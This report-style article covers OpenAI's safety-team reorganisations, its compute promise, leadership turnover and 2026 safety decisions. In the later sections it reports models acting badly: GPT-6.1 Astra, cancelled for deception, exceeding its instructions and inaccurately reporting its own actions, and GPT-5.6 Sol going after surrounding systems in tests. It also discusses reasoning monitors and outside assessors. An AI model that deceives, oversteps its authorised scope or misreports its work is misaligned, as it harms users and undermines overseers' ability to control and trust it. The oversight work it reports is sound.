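Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, before the end of the month to work on automated alignment research and two related subjects, Nordot reported. This was much the same programme as at OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over his responsibilities there, according to a Verge article that TechYes copied. Schulman left for Anthropic in August.

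The work that stayed at OpenAI is harder to trace. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, said that some former members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. But he also estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16 during 2024. Some of those who left did so before OpenAI dissolved the team, so its dissolution can't explain the whole decline.

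### The promise of computing power

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the team's work over four years. Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) cited about six people familiar with the team who said it never got close to that amount. The team had an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

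The promise was also vague. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023, the promise could have meant that the team could use 2,000 of them for all four years, or only 500 at a time. OpenAI could also have provided 100 or 200 for three years and left most of the commitment until the fourth. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team which OpenAI meant.

In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators sent OpenAI a letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, asking whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety. OpenAI answered that it would honour the promise. Altman then posted that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

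The original announcement partly supports Altman's reading, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and it described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate. Counting ordinary safety testing towards the 20% would therefore be a very loose interpretation of the promise.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep its promise on a literal reading. The chips it had secured by 2023 are presumably a small part of what it has now, so keeping the promise would take fairly little of its current computing power. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would let anyone check.

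The refusals are a problem for both sides of the argument about structure. Superalignment depended on executives outside the team for chips, even though critics quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) said a dedicated team like it was the best way to get safety work the resources it needs. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when OpenAI had turned down a request, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who decided. A safety team with its own budget might have done better.

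Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, then stopped working at the company after Altman returned. Nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If influence was the problem, defenders of the July merger could argue that a vice president responsible for both research and safety might be better placed to solve it than the head of a separate team.

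### AGI Readiness

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on its own and the world's capacity to handle increasingly powerful AI, NBC DFW reported. Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree.

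According to Brundage's message to staff, which Obsolete reproduced, the economic research group moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. The other staff would join various teams, and Brundage was arranging with Achiam to pass some projects to Mission Alignment.

The economists kept their group and gained a senior boss in their own field, so their work probably survived the change well, but the policy research may not have. One colleague who had worked on policy questions such as tests for dangerous capabilities also resigned later, telling staff it was hard to see a place at OpenAI to continue that kind of work. The projects that Mission Alignment inherited had to move again or end within about 16 months.

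### Mission Alignment

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and, according to Data Phoenix, attributed the change to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. A spokesperson said the members had moved to different roles doing similar work, but did not say which roles.

The explanation is plausible for a team of seven, but it also means outsiders can't check the claim about similar work. Achiam was the only member whose next job OpenAI announced, and he left the company in July.

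Superalignment did technical research on controlling AI systems, while Mission Alignment, as Platformer described it, promoted the company's mission. Superalignment had about 25 people at the end and had been gone for four months when Altman announced Mission Alignment. Superalignment's research had gone to other research teams, with Schulman taking over from Leike. Several outlets have still described Mission Alignment as its replacement. The Next Web called it "Superalignment's successor" in July 2026, and Gizmodo wrote that it seemed to be one.

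Mission Alignment is more accurately described as a partial successor to AGI Readiness, because it took over some of that team's projects. Mistaking it for a successor to OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI suggests that the company rebuilt that team and then dissolved it again, which the reporting does not support.

### Whether absorbing the teams harmed the work

Superalignment lost its argument over computing power while it was still a team, and Leike's complaints also concern that period. OpenAI's safety testers were under pressure then too, with nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). If OpenAI had absorbed Superalignment a few months earlier, people might now blame that decision for many of these problems.

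The absorbed teams also lost their leaders at about the same time. When research slows after a team's founder resigns and its members move elsewhere, it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. OpenAI has not published how much computing power the former members had before and after the move, or how many of their projects they finished, either of which would help separate the two effects.

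Preparedness may be a better test, because OpenAI continued the work after removing the post of head of preparedness. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that the work was spread across several teams, which handled areas including capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Less than a year later, OpenAI hired Scandinaro as head of preparedness. This suggests its leaders had decided the work needed one person in charge, although they may simply have expected there to be much more of it. In the summer of 2026 Scandinaro gave up the post, and the work again had no separate head.

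OpenAI's safety arrangements have not lasted long. The company ended a planned four-year research programme within a year, and it reinterpreted a public promise after the team people associated with it was gone. This is a good reason to doubt that the July 2026 structure will be permanent, but much weaker evidence that putting safety staff under research leaders makes models less safe.

### Changes of leadership

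The two main safety posts have also changed hands often.

- **July 2024:** OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from head of preparedness to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over.
- **2024:** Johannes Heidecke succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems. Weng left the company in November.
- **About March 2025:** Candela stepped down and became an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI.
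- **February 2026:** Dylan Scandinaro became head of preparedness.
- **July 2026:** Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke as interim head of safety systems, and Scandinaro gave up the preparedness post around the end of the month.

Candela ran preparedness for about eight months and Scandinaro for about five. A new head would need much of that time to learn how the tests work and which executives to persuade. The safety systems team had steadier leadership, since Heidecke stayed for most of two years.

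The Safety and Security Committee had similar turnover at first. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included directors and five senior employees. Eleven months later, only two of the five, the head of security and the chief scientist, were still in the same or similar jobs, according to Obsolete. The other three, Mądry, Weng and Schulman, had all been senior safety staff.

### Why people left

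Lists of departing safety leaders often mix people who left in protest with people who left for other reasons. Leike and Kokotajlo publicly said they left over safety. Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. David Robinson's resignation in 2026 also counts as a protest.

Brundage mainly wanted independence and the freedom to publish. He wrote that OpenAI's limits on publishing, which affected research on AI risk, had "become too much". But he didn't accuse the company of neglecting safety, and he said he was excited to see it invest more in safety culture.

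Weng left to help found a company. Achiam did not give one specific reason when he told colleagues he was leaving, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). Heidecke's reason is not public. Axios also listed Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, among the departures. She left in August 2026 after less than a year, without a public explanation. Mądry, Candela and Scandinaro shouldn't be counted as departures, because they took other jobs at OpenAI. But a former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry's move was alarming, because he had been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

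Former employees' silence is hard to interpret, especially if they left before the summer of 2024. Until then, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company later promised not to hold people to most such agreements. But anyone who left earlier had a strong financial reason not to criticise the company. When Sutskever left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, even though he had voted to fire Altman.

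### Whether OpenAI had done this before

The Next Web wrote that the July merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. It didn't identify the first, and several earlier changes could fit.

The most obvious case is Superalignment, which OpenAI folded into its wider research organisation. But that move was 26 months before July 2026, and it involved one team rather than the whole safety organisation. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment ended within the two years before July 2026, but no report says that either team moved as a group to a research lead.

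Weng's last job at OpenAI fits the dates better. According to TechCrunch's report on the departure, Weng, formerly head of safety systems, had been vice president of research and safety since August 2024. Glaese got the same title 23 months later. If TechCrunch is right, The Next Web was wrong to call Glaese's role "newly created". But the title alone doesn't show that OpenAI had moved its safety teams under research, because OpenAI may have just promoted the person who already ran them.

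The closest match in substance is March 2026, when Altman reportedly handed the safety teams to Chen. But The Next Web didn't mention that change, and "less than two years" would be an odd way to describe a gap of under four months. The claim can't be confirmed as published, although OpenAI had probably put safety under a research executive once before July.

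## Whether safety staff could delay a model or object after July

In the months after Glaese took over the safety teams, OpenAI paused some of its training, held back one model and cancelled the launch of another. It also dismissed three safety and alignment employees and agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work.

The delays show that OpenAI could stop, but they do not establish that the July merger was the reason, because the company had taken similar steps before. The Safety and Security Committee had formally requested two delays by May, and around June OpenAI cut off employees' access to a long-running model that was misbehaving.

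| Decision in 2026 | OpenAI's stated grounds | Who decided | Known part of Glaese or Jain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Its training environments and monitoring needed strengthening | Not established | Glaese described the new requirements to reporters |
| Delay of Astra from 7 August, then release | The model might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI later judged its safeguards adequate | Not established | Glaese presented the Critical finding |
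| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September | The model was too deceptive and too willing to exceed its instructions | Not established | Jain explained the decision |
| Release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Altman or whomever he had designated had formal authority over releases. That does not establish who argued for stopping releases, or whether anyone argued against stopping them.

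### The pause in training

The first pause applied to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's newest models meant for release. It lasted two weeks and took place sometime between 20 July, when the company connected its models to the attack on Hugging Face, and 18 August, when it announced the pause. OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Work on products for customers continued.

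The pause was expensive for OpenAI, which wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that its expanded monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first, so some safety researchers could resume before their colleagues. The Superalignment team had struggled to get such priority in 2023 and 2024. But OpenAI needed the safety researchers' results before it could restart its largest run, so moving them first may have been the quickest way to resume normal work.

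Research executives presented the pause to the public. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that OpenAI wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood what its models could do. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes Glaese as saying, "We have put in place requirements and expectations for safe development". Those requirements would be stricter for riskier work. "We" could mean Glaese's own teams or the whole company.

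Chen could cite this as evidence for integration, since the people responsible for research accepted a rule that slowed it. But OpenAI would probably have paused after the Hugging Face attack under almost any management structure.

Security staff may have had as much to do with the slowed release of Astra as safety staff did. In early August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a cybersecurity conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Security staff had reportedly answered to Brockman since March, so the July merger didn't affect them.

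### The release of Astra

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release, which suggests the government had not ordered the delay.

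OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that designation. The company also said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards were now good enough for release, and gave several reasons.

- In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%.
- In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after surrounding systems in 56% of trials when its usual safeguards were off. Astra never did.
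- Only a small group of testers would at first get the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

OpenAI then released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

A Critical finding triggers the Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development. OpenAI restarted its large training run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, four days before it announced the finding. One could say that OpenAI acted early, since it had been treating Astra as possibly Critical for more than three weeks, or that the formal finding came when it could no longer delay much. It is hard to tell which reading is right without a written standard for Critical safeguards.

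Glaese's documented role in Astra's release was to tell reporters what the model could do, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This does not show that she made the release decision. But OpenAI also cited Astra's improved alignment as a reason to release it, and Glaese probably still ran alignment. If so, one executive was responsible for both improving the model's behaviour and checking it, which is the overlap that people who want safety staff outside research object to.

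### The test before wider internal use

OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that Astra-class models have to pass before employees can use them widely. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, described the test as "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment" (Lehane, 2026). In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called the process "blocking" and said it came before internal use. Under Lehane's wording, a few employees could use a model before it passes, but the overview seems to rule this out.

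This is probably the closest thing to a new power that safety staff have gained since July. It also takes effect earlier than a launch review, as Chen had promised. Suppose a new model ignores an instruction to stay out of a folder in three of 100 trials, and OpenAI accepts at most one. Employees would then have to wait, without a tester first having to persuade a research executive.

Lehane didn't say who chooses the pass mark or who, if anyone, can waive it. If Glaese can do both, safety staff have a firm rule only as long as she wants one. The test also might not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because staff have to run a model to find out whether it passes.

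### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due to be released in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

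Jain's reasons were that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and on another of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

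Of the four decisions, this cancellation is the best evidence that safety findings could stop a product after July. The launch was at most about a month away, and no known attack or leak of the model had forced OpenAI to act. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, so the warning evidently reached somebody who could cancel the release. If those researchers worked in safety systems or alignment, the warning probably went through Glaese.

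The cancellation may not show that safety staff could delay a release. Jain is known to have explained the decision, but not to have made it or pressed for it. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so cancelling a minor update presumably cost less than cancelling a major model would have. The company was also under unusual scrutiny that month and would have struggled to defend releasing a model more deceptive than the last one.

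It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group was involved. The Preparedness Framework doesn't track deception as a category, but OpenAI had said that safeguards for models with Astra's cybersecurity abilities must cover unauthorised actions by the model itself, which would include exceeding its instructions. If the group didn't review GPT-6.1, Jain's place under Glaese would have mattered more.

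OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, so the cancellation seems to have delayed the company by weeks rather than by a whole generation of models. It isn't established who approved GPT-6.2, or whether it was a repaired GPT-6.1. It would be most informative to compare the two models' scores on the two tests where GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor. A clear improvement would suggest that OpenAI kept its standard and fixed the model.

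### The dismissal of three researchers

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. They responded with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In the letter, which is undated, they wrote that OpenAI had fired them "last week". They must have written it in October, because they referred to a promise Altman made on 12 September as last month's.

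All three had studied whether people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. Korbak had also been METR's technical contact during its study of the Hugging Face incident. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Balesni tested models for misalignment and had been a founding member of Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

OpenAI defended the dismissals, which CBS News reported were for an alleged "breach of trust". The accusation concerns the researchers' conduct, not their opinions about safety. A company with valuable secrets has good reason to act if employees pass on confidential material or read messages meant for someone else, and doing safety work wouldn't excuse either.

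Korbak and colleagues denied breaking any rules and responded to several versions of events that they said were circulating.

- They said they had not leaked information to The Information for an article about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and didn't know who had. The article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs.
- Korbak had shared information with outside investigators while OpenAI was still writing its rules for that kind of work, and had tried to follow the rules as they stood.
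- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Balesni had checked with managers, removed sensitive details from documents and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked IT staff to remove it, but they hadn't. Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

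They also mentioned rumours that someone had shared a board-level memo, and said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

Both accounts include the researchers' close contact with outsiders and Wang's opening of a message meant for an executive. The researchers dispute that any of this was improper. Their letter is their own defence, and an outsider would need to see the messages and the policies in force at the time to decide.

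The three may well have worked under Glaese, but they named no managers in the letter, so this isn't established. There is also no evidence that the merger led to the dismissals.

The letter is some evidence that the merger had not stopped people from objecting. The three wrote that they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly "until last week", when the new structure was about three months old. They also said that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. This is probably the public letter about slowing AI development that Forlini dates to after the Hugging Face attack. Signing it may not have taken much courage, because OpenAI was soon describing its own policy as "pacing".

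Korbak had also publicly criticised an OpenAI model. Forkast, a weak source, reported that Korbak and another researcher, Marcus Williams, were worried that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The letter doesn't connect that criticism with the dismissals. Pachocki had publicly called this kind of monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse, so Korbak was not really contradicting the company's leadership.

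Balesni's account also bears on whether staff can take an objection outside the research organisation. If it is accurate, Balesni was discussing safety policy with directors as an ordinary researcher. That access was informal and did not prevent Balesni from losing the job. Supporters of independence want Jain to have such access by right.

The effect on those who stayed is harder to judge. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues at OpenAI had become afraid to speak and that nobody could tell any more which contacts with outsiders were acceptable. They had left OpenAI by then, so they presumably relied on what people there told them. They asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help the company show when someone had broken one.

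### The outside assessors

The researchers' first request was that OpenAI keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". They feared the company would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. Instead, on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, whose staff it calls embedded assessors.

| Assessor | Subject | Notable limit |
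|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
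| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | It can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms.

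Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, begins a six-week assessment pilot with OpenAI in early December. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

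Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objected that the assessors had narrow remits, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Both comments appear in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible organisations, but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

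In September OpenAI set out principles for outside assessors, including that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Allowing this time is common practice with security flaws, because publishing one early helps attackers. It is less clearly justified for a finding that a model deceives its users, since users could protect themselves if they knew.

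### Whether assessors can replace internal independence

The assessors solve part of the problem that critics saw in July. Their careers don't depend on Glaese or Chen, though they may want OpenAI to invite them back. Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee an unredacted version of its findings and can complain to it directly, so the directors will get some information that hasn't passed through OpenAI's research managers. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said that Jain can also go directly to the committee.

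But this information will cover only a few topics and arrive slowly. Transluce's pilot runs into January, and Apollo's will finish around March if it started when Apollo announced it. OpenAI could release another model before either reports. A tester inside the company who sees a strange result can tell a manager the same day, and may be the only person who knows it is strange.

Transluce's published terms give it no power to delay a model, so its work is closer to an audit than to the independent authority that investigators wanted at NASA. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreements, warned that such assessments "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight. At OpenAI, Altman and the committee decide how much weight the findings get.

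Outside assessors also depend on insiders, who can tell them which tests nobody trusts or which results a report left out. Under Apollo's arrangement, OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, MPR News reported. OpenAI says assessors can ask to add people to the list. But an employee already nervous after the dismissals could not raise a concern with Apollo confidentially.
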